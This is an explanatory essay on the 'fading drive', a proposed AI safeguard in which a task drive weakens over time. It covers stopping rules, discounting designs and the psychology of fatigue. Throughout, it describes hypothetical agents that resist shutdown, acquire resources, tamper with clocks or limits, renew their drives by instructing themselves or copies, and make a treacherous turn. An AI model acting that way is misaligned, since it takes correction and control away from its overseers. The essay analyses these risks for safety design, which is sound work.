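# Building a fading drive into AI systems as a safeguard: how it would work, what it would cost and the objections

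## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

A fading drive is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence. A system's motivation to pursue its task would weaken by design, so that the system would eventually stop even if nobody intervened. The proposal concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent's task drive is how strongly its choices favour the task over its other goals, saving effort or doing nothing. In the usual theoretical model of an agent, that strength never changes. A fading drive would weaken with time, with work done or with results achieved.

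An agent told by its owners to make paperclips might value a day's output at 100 points and subtract a fixed 10 points for the effort of a day's work. It will work every day as long as those values stay the same. But if the value of the clips halves each week, a day's output will be worth 12.5 points after three weeks, and the agent will still work. A few days later the value will drop below 10 and the agent will stop, even though there is wire left and nobody has switched it off. Saying that this agent cares less about paperclips each day means only that it chooses as if it did.

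A fading drive would limit the damage from a badly written goal. The owners would not have to notice their mistake in time, because the system's drive to pursue the goal would run out anyway. No research programme has this name. The idea appears in a magazine column, some forum posts and a few papers that approach it from psychology or decision theory. There is much more writing on why a capable agent would keep pursuing its goal, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

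### Why an agent would not stop by itself

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined designers who mistakenly give a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It could do this without malice, just by following the standard account of choice, in which an idealised agent has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. The agent scores each action by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. If utility is the number of paperclips, the agent always prefers more of them.

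Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the example of a chess-playing robot to work out what else follows from having a goal, and Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, explains the reasoning. The robot prefers actions that prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it ranks a future without chess very low. Roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug the machine may therefore not hold. The robot also resists attempts to rewrite its utility function so that it plays checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His drives are by-products of having a goal, whereas the task drive is the strength of the goal itself. A fading task drive would be one way to counteract the drives he describes.

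Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument its general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually advance that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers never made it value survival. Another is keeping its goals intact, because a later self with different goals would not serve the present ones. Bostrom thinks this aim is more basic than self-preservation for software, which can copy itself, because losing the original may hardly matter if a copy has the same goal. A third is acquiring resources, because with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, and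 acquiring more keeps getting easier.

Giving the agent a finite goal, the obvious fix, does not guarantee that it will stop. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Each further check makes it slightly more certain, though by less than the one before. The agent therefore keeps checking, and keeps gathering resources for the checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

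Bostrom says the agent in this case goes on without limit if doing so has no relevant downside for it, a condition that is important for fading drives. He also allows that agents may often find expansion not worthwhile if they lack ways to expand that take few resources. On this argument, an agent with a goal won't necessarily take everything it can, but its reasons for acquiring more do not go away by themselves, so something has to outweigh them. A fading drive is meant to ensure that they are eventually outweighed.

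Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets out the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In Thornley's example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people can turn it off and could not prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends on what they want. A more powerful agent might know about its off switch and be able to disable it, so the outcome would also depend on what the agent wants. Many goals favour staying on; Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By Thornley's first theorem, roughly, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating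 enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

All of this describes agents by their utility functions, but developers train present-day AI agents rather than writing utility functions into them. During training, the system tries things, and a signal called reward reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Thornley describes this as automated trial and error on an enormous scale, and says the engineers have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems. A designer who makes the reward fade therefore has no assurance that the agent will end up with a fading drive.

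### Where the idea comes from

*The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (Boyden, 2009), the earliest of the proposal's sources, recommends the reverse, a drive that lasts. Edward Boyden, a brain engineer at MIT, took up the forecast that machines will design smarter machines, which will design smarter ones still. He thought this loop might stop for lack of motivation. He found a superintelligent machine like Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who mostly sits around and complains, as plausible as the conquering machines of films. A really advanced intelligence, he wrote, might work out that the sun has only a few billion years left and spend the time playing video games. Boyden wanted engineers to build in "motivation amplification", a continued desire to sustain one's own motivation as intelligence grows. He feared a fixed point in the mathematical sense, a state that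 a process reproduces once it gets there and that nearby states often move towards.

A fading drive is meant to have a similar result, an agent that settles down and stays settled. But Boyden offers no evidence that intelligence wears motivation away, and Bostrom argues that it need not. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. If he is right, we can't count on a paperclip maker losing interest as it becomes more intelligent, and its designers would have to build in that loss of interest.

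A worry similar to Boyden's appears in recent work on long-running personal AI agents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats declining effort as a defect and proposes a fix. In its simulation, agents on fixed contracts lost half their effort every 41.5 tasks under one regime and every 298.6 under the most durable one. When reviews and promotions kept renewing the contract, mean effort held at 0.556, compared with at most 0.0036 without renewal. The simulator reproduces what the paper's own theorem predicts, so these figures are little evidence of how language models behave, but they do show that the commercial interest is in keeping effort from fading.

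The safety version appears in Henage's (2022) *Laziness in AI*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Henage starts from instrumental convergence, which implies that even an AI of merely human intelligence would seek more computing power, protection against shutdown, money and contacts. Yet humans mostly do not behave like this. Henage attributes the difference to motivation, since people like comfort, dislike hard work and are content to do what everyone else is doing. He remarks that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world, and that lazy people are often nice and willing to answer questions. He suggests harsh utility penalties for hard work, especially hard work right now, and then asks whether this is "an insanely bad idea".

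Henage's observation about lazy people conflates low drive with low power. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts his diagnosis that an AI which seeks power is in a sense trying too hard, but distinguishes the two. It asks people who claim to have no large ambitions whether they would still decline to wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it for them. The same small effort achieves more as an agent becomes more capable, so the record of lazy humans is weak evidence about lazy machines. Henage's penalty also isn't a fade, strictly speaking, because it penalizes work without reducing the desire for results.

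Other proposals come closer to an actual stopping point. *Lazy AI*, another LessWrong post, proposes rewarding a system for finishing a task to a good-enough level and then going dormant. Muraven's *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) borrows from human psychology to propose a "goal fatigue" that keeps an agent from pursuing any goal indefinitely. People new to the subject often ask why we can't just write a time limit into the utility function, so that the agent makes as many paperclips as it can until a certain date, after which its only goal is to shut down. The usual replies are that the agent may tamper with the clock or remove the limit, and that nobody knows how to train a system to really adopt such a goal.

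Omohundro's 2013 post helps to explain why anyone would put the limit inside the agent's motives when an ordinary timer could cut the power. He wants early systems to come with a mathematical proof that they shut down in specified conditions, but a proof holds only for a model of the machine and its surroundings. A system with a motive to break its constraints would look for places where the model and the physical world differ, so he advises choosing utility functions under which the system also "wants" to obey. He would not rely on that motive alone, because the system may understand the constraint differently from the people who wrote it. On this view, a fading drive would supplement an external limit such as a timer rather than replace it.

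### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who like the idea of a fading drive hope it will achieve different things, and a design that achieves one may not help at all with another.

The most modest aim is to stop a runaway process. For this, the drive only has to get low before the harm grows too large. The paperclip maker that quits in its fourth week may have used up the wire, but it has not started turning the warehouse into paperclips. In his essay on the paperclip goal, Bostrom thought the last step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days rather than years, and a half-life of a week is very slow by comparison.

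Preventing long-range plotting is a separate aim, and it requires the agent to give little weight to far-future results from the very beginning. A drive can fade without meeting this requirement. If the value the agent places on a clip depends on the day it makes its choice, then on the first day it values a clip ten years away as highly as a clip today, and it has every reason to spend that day setting up a factory that will run without it. If the value depends instead on the day the clip appears, clips ten years away hardly count even on the first day, and the factory isn't worth building. One reader of Henage's post had this aim in mind when he suggested giving AI systems a strong time preference. He wanted to rule out long plots and to make any "treacherous turn", the moment when an apparently cooperative system moves against its overseers, come too early to succeed.

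The third hope is that the agent would be easier to interrupt. In the opening example, with each day's clips valued by the day they appear, an agent shut down on the first morning loses about 720 points, the value of all the work it would still have done minus the effort. By the start of the fourth week, the loss is about 4 points. An agent with a constant drive and a year of work ahead of it would lose 32,850. The fade therefore shrinks the reason to resist, but that reason is strongest when the agent is new, which is also when its owners are most likely to discover that they have given it the wrong goal. Making an agent less patient gains some safety at shutdown but loses some usefulness. Thornley's third theorem concerns the same trade-off: agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence whether someone presses the shutdown button later, and the more patient they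 are, the greater the losses they will accept.

### What any version has to settle

Designers must first decide what fades. It could be the weight on paperclips in a utility function, the reward during training, or the amount of effort the agent may spend, and one can fade without the others.

A fading drive changes an agent's choices only if the agent weighs that drive against something else. If an agent values only paperclips, halving their weight changes nothing, since it still prefers two clips to one. The fading drive in the opening example had an effect only because the agent counted 10 points for effort, and present systems may give effort no weight. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer whom Willison (2026) quotes, complains that "work costs nothing to an LLM", a large language model of the kind behind today's AI agents, and that such models will therefore pile up code without end.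 His subject is bad software, but an agent that didn't count effort against working would also keep working however weak its drive became.

The designer also has to choose how to measure the fade: by calendar days, computing time, tasks completed or clips produced. This choice affects how the agent behaves. An agent whose drive fades by the calendar has a reason to hurry, while one whose drive fades with each clip may go on for years if poor wire slows production. The design also has to specify whether a copy of the agent, or another program that it starts, inherits the fade so far or begins again at full strength.

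The last question is what the agent does once the drive has faded. It might sit idle, wait for instructions or switch itself off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) warns that an agent designed to end itself would itself be a safety risk. An agent with several goals will turn to whichever is strongest once its drive to make paperclips has faded, and its designers may have barely thought about that goal because it had never affected what the agent did.

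## What has to be specified for a drive to fade

Halving the weight on paperclips doesn't change the choices of an agent that values only paperclips, because utility, as decision theorists define it, has no fixed scale. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent choosing among gambles acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, provided its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, and it never prefers them in a circle. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to it. Mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change how it ranks them. Adding a constant to the agent's utility function, or multiplying the function by any positive number, gives another function that fits the same choices equally well.

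An agent that values only clips and must choose between 80 clips for certain and a 90% chance of 100 will gamble, because the expected values are 80 and 90. If its designers cut the weight on clips to a thousandth of what it was, the values become 0.08 and 0.09, so it still gambles. Its choice can change only when the weight reaches exactly zero, because all options then tie and expected value no longer determines what it does.

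### Something has to stay fixed

The weight on clips matters only if the designers also give something else a value in the same units and keep that value from fading. The simplest candidate is an effort cost, which the agent subtracts from the value of each action. Some animals seem to choose this way. Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023), in *Worth the work?*, had two macaques choose between options that differed in reward size and the physical effort required. A model that subtracted an effort cost from the reward's value predicted new choices better than models in which effort shrinks the reward along a parabolic or exponential curve. The effort cost also depended on how much effort the monkeys had experienced before. In an AI, such adaptation could undo the fade. If the effort cost halves whenever the weight on clips halves, the ratio between them stays the same and the agent keeps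 working.

A competing goal can also make the agent stop making clips. If keeping the warehouse tidy is always worth 2 points an hour, the agent will switch to tidying, rather than stop working, once an hour of making clips is worth less than that. Designers can instead name a default action and have the agent depart from it only when it expects to gain more than a fixed margin. Unlike a penalty for effort, the margin is the same for easy and hard work.

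Raising the penalty on effort while keeping the weight on clips fixed has the same effect as fading the drive. An agent whose effort penalty doubles every four hours makes the same choices as one whose drive halves every four hours, because their utility functions differ only in scale. Human tiredness may be closer to a rising penalty. In *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, people who had to keep squeezing at a set force rated the effort as more burdensome when it was harder and when it lasted longer. The two methods differ once the agent has other goals, because a rising effort penalty reduces everything the agent does, while a fading weight on the task frees it to pursue something else.

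### The stopping rule

Suppose an hour's clips are worth v points when the agent starts and an hour's effort costs c points. Let w(t) be the weight on clips after t hours, and H its half-life, the time in which it falls by half. Then

w(t) = 2^(−t/H)

and the agent works for as long as w(t) × v is greater than c. It stops when the two are equal, which happens after H × log₂(v/c) hours. With v = 10, c = 2 and a half-life of four hours, that is 4 × log₂(5), or about 9.3 hours. By then the weight has fallen to 0.2 and another hour's clips are worth only the 2 points that they cost.

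| Value of an hour's clips at the start | Effort cost per hour | Hours until the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 0 | never |

Doubling the stake adds one half-life, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten. Designers who badly misjudge how much the agent values clips will therefore still have an agent that stops within days, provided that it counts some effort cost. This tolerance for error comes from the exponential curve, and other curves lack it. A weight of 1/(1 + t/4) also falls by half in the first four hours, but an agent with that weight would stop after 16 hours in the basic case and after more than two years if the stake were a thousand times larger.

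The rule also depends on the value arriving hour by hour. An agent one hour away from finishing a job worth 100 points compares that hour's effort with the whole 100, so it will work the last hour at any time up to about 22.6 hours after it started, long after it would have stopped making clips.

As the drive fades, the agent stops doing routine work first. The last actions to stop are those that achieve the most for the least effort, such as ordering a new factory. The agent loses about 0.03 points by sending a message that takes one minute. If the message would lead to 10 points' worth of clips, the agent will still send it after 32 hours. A small drive is enough when the effort is small, which is the same problem as with the genie and malaria.

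Much therefore depends on what counts as effort. A commenter on Henage's post suggested measuring it in joules and gave the example of an AI that values smiles. The AI could speak kindly to everyone or wire up their facial muscles. The wiring takes far more energy, so a lazy AI would prefer kind words. The harmful option takes more energy in that example, but the factory order shows that harmful options don't always take more effort.

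### Henage's scheme for a lazy AI

Henage sketches a scheme in which the amount at stake halves every hour. Each hour, half of the utility the agent has not yet secured depends on keeping its work below some threshold. An agent that obeys has secured 50% of its utility for good after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. After ten hours less than 0.1% remains, but if nothing outside the scheme has value, the agent will pursue that remainder just as it pursued the whole.

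In effect, the scheme limits how hard the agent works in each hour. If the agent overworks in the next hour, it loses half of whatever is still at stake. The most it can gain by overworking, including from success at its task, is the other half, so at best it breaks even. This is a strong deterrent, but it is equally strong in every hour, so the task drive never fades relative to the laziness. The agent can also work just below the threshold forever.

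The result is worse if the task has a fixed value. Suppose the rewards for laziness add up to 100 points, with the first hour worth 50, the second 25 and so on, while finishing the task is worth 1 point and takes one hour of overwork. Laziness is still worth about 1.6 points in the sixth hour but only about 0.8 in the seventh, so the agent then starts work, because its laziness has faded while its task drive hasn't. The post doesn't specify which of these arrangements applies, and they produce opposite behaviour.

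### Choosing a clock

The t in the formula could count wall-clock hours, steps, computation or results, and each of these goes wrong in a different way.

A drive that fades with wall time keeps fading while the agent waits. If the agent asks for approval to buy wire and the owner answers eight hours later, its drive has fallen to a quarter, though it has done no work. If the answer comes after a weekend, the agent won't resume at all. A limit on hours is also a weak limit on work, because an agent moved to hardware ten times as fast can do the equivalent of 93 hours' work at its original speed before it stops.

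Counting steps avoids the waiting problem, but steps can vary greatly in size. An agent can write one program that carries out ten thousand operations and run it as a single step. Counting computation instead makes the limit harder to evade in this way, as long as the count includes every machine the agent uses. A commenter on Henage's post proposes minimising the computation that goes into planning, and argues that people would find simpler plans easier to understand and respond to. But this would also reduce the computation the agent spends checking whether its plan is safe.

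A drive that fades as the agent produces results stays strong while poor wire or a jammed machine holds up production. It is a form of satiation, which raises separate questions about what counts as a result. Designers could run several clocks at once and use whichever gives the lowest weight, so that the agent stops when any of them runs out. The drive would then fade even while a machine is jammed, but there would be more cases like the weekend.

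A fading drive also needs a rule for when the fading starts over. If each new instruction restores the drive in full, an agent that gets an instruction every hour never drops below 84% of its original drive. An agent that can give itself instructions, or get another program to send them, could keep its drive that high indefinitely.

### What the agent does at rest

The stopping rule compares work with an alternative worth zero, and someone has to decide what that alternative is. Doing nothing may be harmless for a program that answers questions, but it is dangerous for a drone in flight or a controller that regulates a pump. The paperclip maker may have placed a standing order for wire, and the deliveries will continue after it stops acting, so the specification of the resting state also has to cover processes that the agent has already started.

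Closing down properly takes effort as well. Suppose cancelling the orders and handing over the records takes half an hour, which the agent counts as a loss of 1 point, and the agent values this work at 3 points as part of its task. After 9.3 hours the weight is 0.2, so the work is worth 0.6 points, less than the 1 point lost, and the agent leaves the records as they are. To prevent this, the designers have to keep the value of closing down from fading. They have to do the same for any safety rule that the agent follows only because it helps with the task.

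The effort penalty can give the agent an unwanted motive to resist being restarted. Suppose its owners plan to restore its drive tomorrow and have it work another ten hours. At full strength, the agent would value the clips it would make at 100 points. But if the drive's weight has fallen to 0.1 and the agent judges tomorrow's work by that weight, it values the clips at 10 points against an effort penalty of 20. Working would leave it 10 points worse off, so it would put up to 10 points' worth of effort into preventing the restart. An agent at rest has to be indifferent to being put back to work, and a low task drive doesn't ensure that.

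### Letting choices become noisier

A designer might try to weaken a drive by making the agent less consistent. Under the softmax rule, a common model of noisy choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility and β is the precision. The agent nearly always takes the best option when β is high, and picks at random when β is zero. The size of the utilities does matter under this rule, because halving every utility has the same effect as halving β.

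But an agent that chooses at random does not reliably rest. Suppose it can work for a net 8 points, rest for 0, or wipe the order database for −20. With β = 1, it will wipe the database less than once in a trillion choices. If β halves every four hours, then after 12 hours the agent works 72% of the time, rests 26% and wipes the database 2%. After 20 hours the chance of wiping is 19%, and in the long run it approaches a third. If resting were only one of a thousand possible actions, the agent would end up resting 0.1% of the time.

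Fading only the value of the clips, and not the precision, works much better. After 12 hours such an agent rests 68% of the time, and its chance of wiping the database is still only about one in a billion. Even when the clips are worth nothing to it, it keeps working 12% of the time, and higher precision would reduce that. Some noisy agents fall back on habits instead of choosing evenly among all actions. Those habits then become their resting behaviour, so the designers need to have checked them.

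Small risks also accumulate over many choices. A commenter on Henage's post makes this point about a related way of limiting how hard an AI optimises. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step in building a bomb, and the bomb takes ten steps, an agent that acts for long enough will almost certainly finish it, after 10,000 actions on average. An agent that has drifted into random behaviour without stopping will eventually take that many.

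### Muraven's goal fatigue

The psychologist Mark Muraven makes the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*. He weakens the agent's ability to suppress its other goals and leaves the strength of the current goal unchanged. His agent has several basic goals, and any action serves only one or two of them, so it picks one goal and suppresses the rest to avoid distraction. The longer the suppression lasts, the weaker it gets, even if the surroundings haven't changed and the work is going well. Eventually the agent switches to another goal, which Muraven allows may have a lower priority than the old one.

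He gives no formula, and it isn't obvious how the agent would switch to a lower priority. If clips are worth 10 points an hour and tidying is worth 6, an agent that can no longer suppress the thought of tidying will still choose clips. It will switch to tidying only if the value of tidying builds up while the agent neglects it, the value of clips falls, or the choice is partly random.

Suppose the agent does switch from making clips to tidying. While it tidies, it has to suppress its goal of making clips, and that suppression also weakens with time, so the agent returns to the clips. Goal fatigue therefore makes an agent rotate among its goals without ever stopping. With two goals, it might spend half its time on clips, which would halve the rate at which it uses up wire but would not limit the total. Muraven claims that a misspecified goal will be corrected in the long run because suppression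 weakens, but his mechanism only interrupts the goal, since the agent later returns to it.

Muraven also suggests that external rewards or the importance of a goal could let the agent override its fatigue for a while. People do something similar. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks, but some chose the harder one more often when it promised a larger reward. This override is a problem for a safeguard because an agent that pursues a bad goal to extremes probably ranks that goal as very important, so its fatigue would be weakest when people most needed it.

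### Do people actually tire in this way?

Muraven bases his argument on humans, who rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. He thinks this is partly because self-control is a limited resource. Psychologists call the supposed drop in self-control after use ego depletion, and they usually test for it with two tasks in a row. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the design in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. Some participants start with a task that demands self-control and others with one that doesn't, and then everyone does a second task that demands it. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

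Early results looked strong. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their analysis of published studies had found a difference between the groups of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). Another team corrected for bias in small studies and got a figure close to zero. Hagger and many colleagues then ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect of 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

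Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried again with 36 laboratories, 3,531 people and tasks that experts on depletion had helped to choose. Some participants crossed out every letter "e" in a text, then either continued or switched to a more complicated rule. They then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible to trace, and could stop whenever they liked. Others wrote a story, with or without a ban on words containing "a" or "n", and then answered questions that required careful guessing. The overall effect was 0.06, and the data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the moderate effect the team had specified in advance. Muraven was a co-author, and his laboratory's estimate was −0.02.

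The tracing task is the most relevant to a fading drive because it measures when people quit. People who had done the harder version of the first task quit after about 16.4 minutes on average, roughly 27 seconds sooner than the others. That difference was statistically significant but tiny. Across both sets of tasks, people who had done the harder version reported more fatigue but rated their motivation for the second task about the same as the others did.

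Defenders of the theory reply that such tasks are too short to deplete anyone. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) maintains that researchers have now firmly replicated the effect and recommends longer and stronger manipulations. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a demanding 30-to-40-minute eye-movement task and found effects of 0.31 to 0.35 across 14 samples and 2,078 people. That is good evidence that long, hard work impairs what people do next. Muraven's mechanism also requires the impairment to keep growing as the work goes on. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) looked for such growth in an online experiment and found none, but it also found no depletion at all, so it is a weak test of how depletion develops.

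An engineer could program fatigue into a machine even if humans had none. But these results weaken the argument that evolution has already tested the mechanism and that fatigue is what keeps people from obsession. An effect of a third of a standard deviation after half an hour of hard work doesn't explain why almost nobody devotes their life to a single goal like making paperclips.

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) explains fatigue without assuming a resource that runs out. Some mental processes can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task means giving up the best alternative use. In this model, the feeling of effort reflects that loss and leads people to put less into the task. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about this account. *When do we experience effort?* claims that there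 are two decisive objections to explaining the experience of effort by costs. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats energy costs and opportunity costs as compatible, and adds that the mental processes themselves weaken with time on task.

Opportunity cost is at least easy to put into an AI's stopping rule, by setting c to the value of the best thing the agent could be doing instead. But it restrains only an agent that has to choose between activities. A person who keeps making paperclips gives up whatever else they could have done that evening, whereas a program that can start a second copy of itself can do both, so its opportunity cost falls to the price of the extra computing power.

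## Drives that weaken with time

Halving the weight on clips every week could mean three different things. The weight could depend on how far in the future a clip will appear, on the date it will appear, or on the date the agent makes its decision. Each rule produces a different agent, and under one of them the agent never stops working.

The agent from the opening example illustrates the difference. A day's clips are worth 100 points to it before any weighting, a day's effort subtracts 10 points, and the half-life is a week. Let v(s) be the unweighted value of the clips made on day s, c(s) the points subtracted for effort that day, and r(s) = v(s) − c(s) the net value.

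### Three designs

Design A is ordinary discounting, which economists and computer scientists use widely. On day t the agent maximises

r(t) + g·r(t+1) + g²·r(t+2) + …

where g is a number between 0 and 1. For a half-life of one week, g is about 0.906. Clips due next week count half as much as today's, but when next week comes, the agent will count that day's clips in full. Every morning it compares 100 points with 10 and goes to work. It is impatient, but it never tires.

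Design B attaches the weight to the calendar. Clips made on day s have the weight w(s), whichever day the agent is deciding on, so on day t it maximises

w(t)·r(t) + w(t+1)·r(t+1) + w(t+2)·r(t+2) + …

This looks like a fade, since the weights keep falling. But if they fall geometrically, so that w(s) = g^s, every term contains the factor g^t, and taking it out leaves

g^t × [r(t) + g·r(t+1) + g²·r(t+2) + …]

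Design A maximises the expression in brackets. Multiplying that expression by a positive number doesn't change which choice maximises it, so this agent makes the same choices as design A and, like design A, works forever.

Design B winds down only if the value of the clips fades faster than the penalty for effort. If the weight applies only to the clips, the agent adds up w(s)·v(s) − c(s) over the remaining days, and it stops after 24 days, when a day's clips are worth less than the 10 points of effort. If the penalty for effort also fades, halving every two weeks, the agent takes about twice as long to stop.

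A routine step in the mathematics can undo the fade. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a paper on idealised learning agents, allows weights that depend on the date and divides the agent's return at each moment by the sum of the remaining weights. This division is harmless if the return includes everything the agent values. But if designers use geometric weights and subtract a fixed penalty for effort after the division, then after a hundred days the agent still values a day's clips as highly, relative to effort, as it did on its first day.

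Design C applies a single weight to all future clips, and that weight depends on the day of the decision. On day t, the agent adds up w(t)·v(s) − c(s) over the remaining days. On the first day, clips due in a year count as much as today's. A week later, all of them count half as much as they did. Of the designs, this one is closest to the everyday idea of growing tired of a job.

The designs also differ in how much the agent loses if someone shuts it down. The table assumes that the agent has a year of work ahead and, in design C, expects to carry out its plans.

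| Design | Points lost by shutdown on the first morning | Points lost after three weeks | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary discounting | 955 | 955 | never |
| B: calendar weight, fixed effort cost | 722 | 4 | after 24 days |
| C: present drive, fixed effort cost | 32,850 | 860 | after 24 days |

On its first day, the agent in design C has as much reason to resist shutdown as an agent whose drive never fades. Design B is therefore the better choice for designers who want an agent that is easy to interrupt, even though both agents stop on the same day.

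### Why later selves may disagree

The agent in design C also makes plans that it won't carry out. On the first morning it plans to work all year, but it stops after 24 days, even though it has learned nothing new. By the values it had that first morning, those 24 days earn 2,160 points and stopping forgoes another 30,690. Its plans are therefore time-inconsistent, and on the first morning it has a reason to restrict its later choices.

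The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in people in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. He might value champagne on 26 September according to how far away that date is, or because it is his birthday. Only the first weight changes as the day approaches. Weighting by distance makes people revise their plans unless value falls by the same proportion with every year of delay. In that case, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so someone who decided in 1956 how to divide spending between those two years will confirm the decision in 1957.

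Many people don't discount in this way. They would rather have $50 in three years and three weeks than $20 in three years, but they would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give this example and extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent has a list of weights for future days, and may use a different list each day it makes a decision. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is the first list from that day on, multiplied by a positive constant.

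Multiplying the weights the agent gives to clips on different days by the same positive constant changes none of its choices, but any other change to the weights can make it reverse an earlier choice. Suppose that on day 1 the agent counts a clip on day 10 twice as much as a clip on day 20, and that by day 5 it counts it three times as much. If the agent is offered either one clip on day 10 or 2.5 clips on day 20, it will choose the 2.5 clips when asked on day 1 and the one clip when asked on day 5.

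Design C passes this test only if the agent values nothing but clips, and then the fade has no effect, because w(t) multiplies all future clips by the same constant. If the agent also counts effort at full weight, the rate at which it trades effort for clips changes from day to day, so its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. Design B's fade can affect the agent's choices without making it inconsistent, because the agent gives day 20's clips and effort the same values whether it is planning on day 1 or on day 5.

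Time limits can also make an agent's plans consistent or inconsistent, depending on whether the limit is fixed or moves. An agent that values nothing after midnight on Friday has consistent plans. If it instead values nothing more than a day ahead, the limit moves forward each day, so its plans are inconsistent and it never winds down. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving limit never gets any reward. It can take a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. Because it looks only two steps ahead, it always prefers to wait one more step. An ordinary discounter with g = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4. Game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth like this, but serious trouble seems rare, presumably because few games have rewards of this kind.

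Small departures from consistency do little harm. In an earlier version of the work, *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter put an upper limit on the agent's loss, judged by its first list, by adding up the differences between the lists it uses at successive times. So rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic will not ruin a consistent design.

A consistent weight that falls every day can still make the agent more farsighted over time. If clips made on day s have a weight of 1/s², the weight on day 10 halves by day 14, but the weight on day 1,000 takes until day 1,414 to halve. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which tried several kinds of discounting on an idealised agent, describes this lengthening horizon as an advantage, but it is a drawback in a failsafe because long-term projects keep their value for longer. Suppose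 the agent can order a factory that would produce 100 points' worth of clips every day from then on. On day 100, the factory is worth about 1 point under the 1/s² weight and 0.05 points under a weekly half-life. On day 1,000, it is still worth 0.1 points under the 1/s² weight but practically nothing under the half-life.

### A half-life short enough to prevent a takeover

*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a LessWrong post by EulersApprentice, proposes making an AI discount the future with a half-life much shorter than a human's. The paperclip maker in the post could start a plan to take over the world with a ten-minute phone call, but it doesn't, because the clips would not arrive for about half a year. EulersApprentice wants the short half-life for prototypes, so that people can test them without endangering the world, and would lengthen it gradually as confidence in the AI grew. Because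 this is ordinary discounting, it limits how far ahead the agent plans but never makes it stop.

The post also estimates how short the half-life has to be. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. With a couple of orders of magnitude added for the benefit of being left undisturbed, a takeover is worth roughly 10³⁰ ordinary units, or about 2¹⁰⁰. Each half-life of delay halves that value, so a takeover that needs more than 100 half-lives is worth less than one unit today. With a half-life of one second, the AI would have to succeed within 100 seconds.

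As with the stopping rule, a prize a thousand times larger would raise the limit by only about ten half-lives. But the same limit applies to useful work. A job worth 128 (2⁷) times as much as a small immediate reward is not worth doing if it takes more than 7 half-lives, which is seven seconds for an AI with a half-life of one second. Even a job worth a million times as much is not worth doing if it takes more than 20 half-lives.

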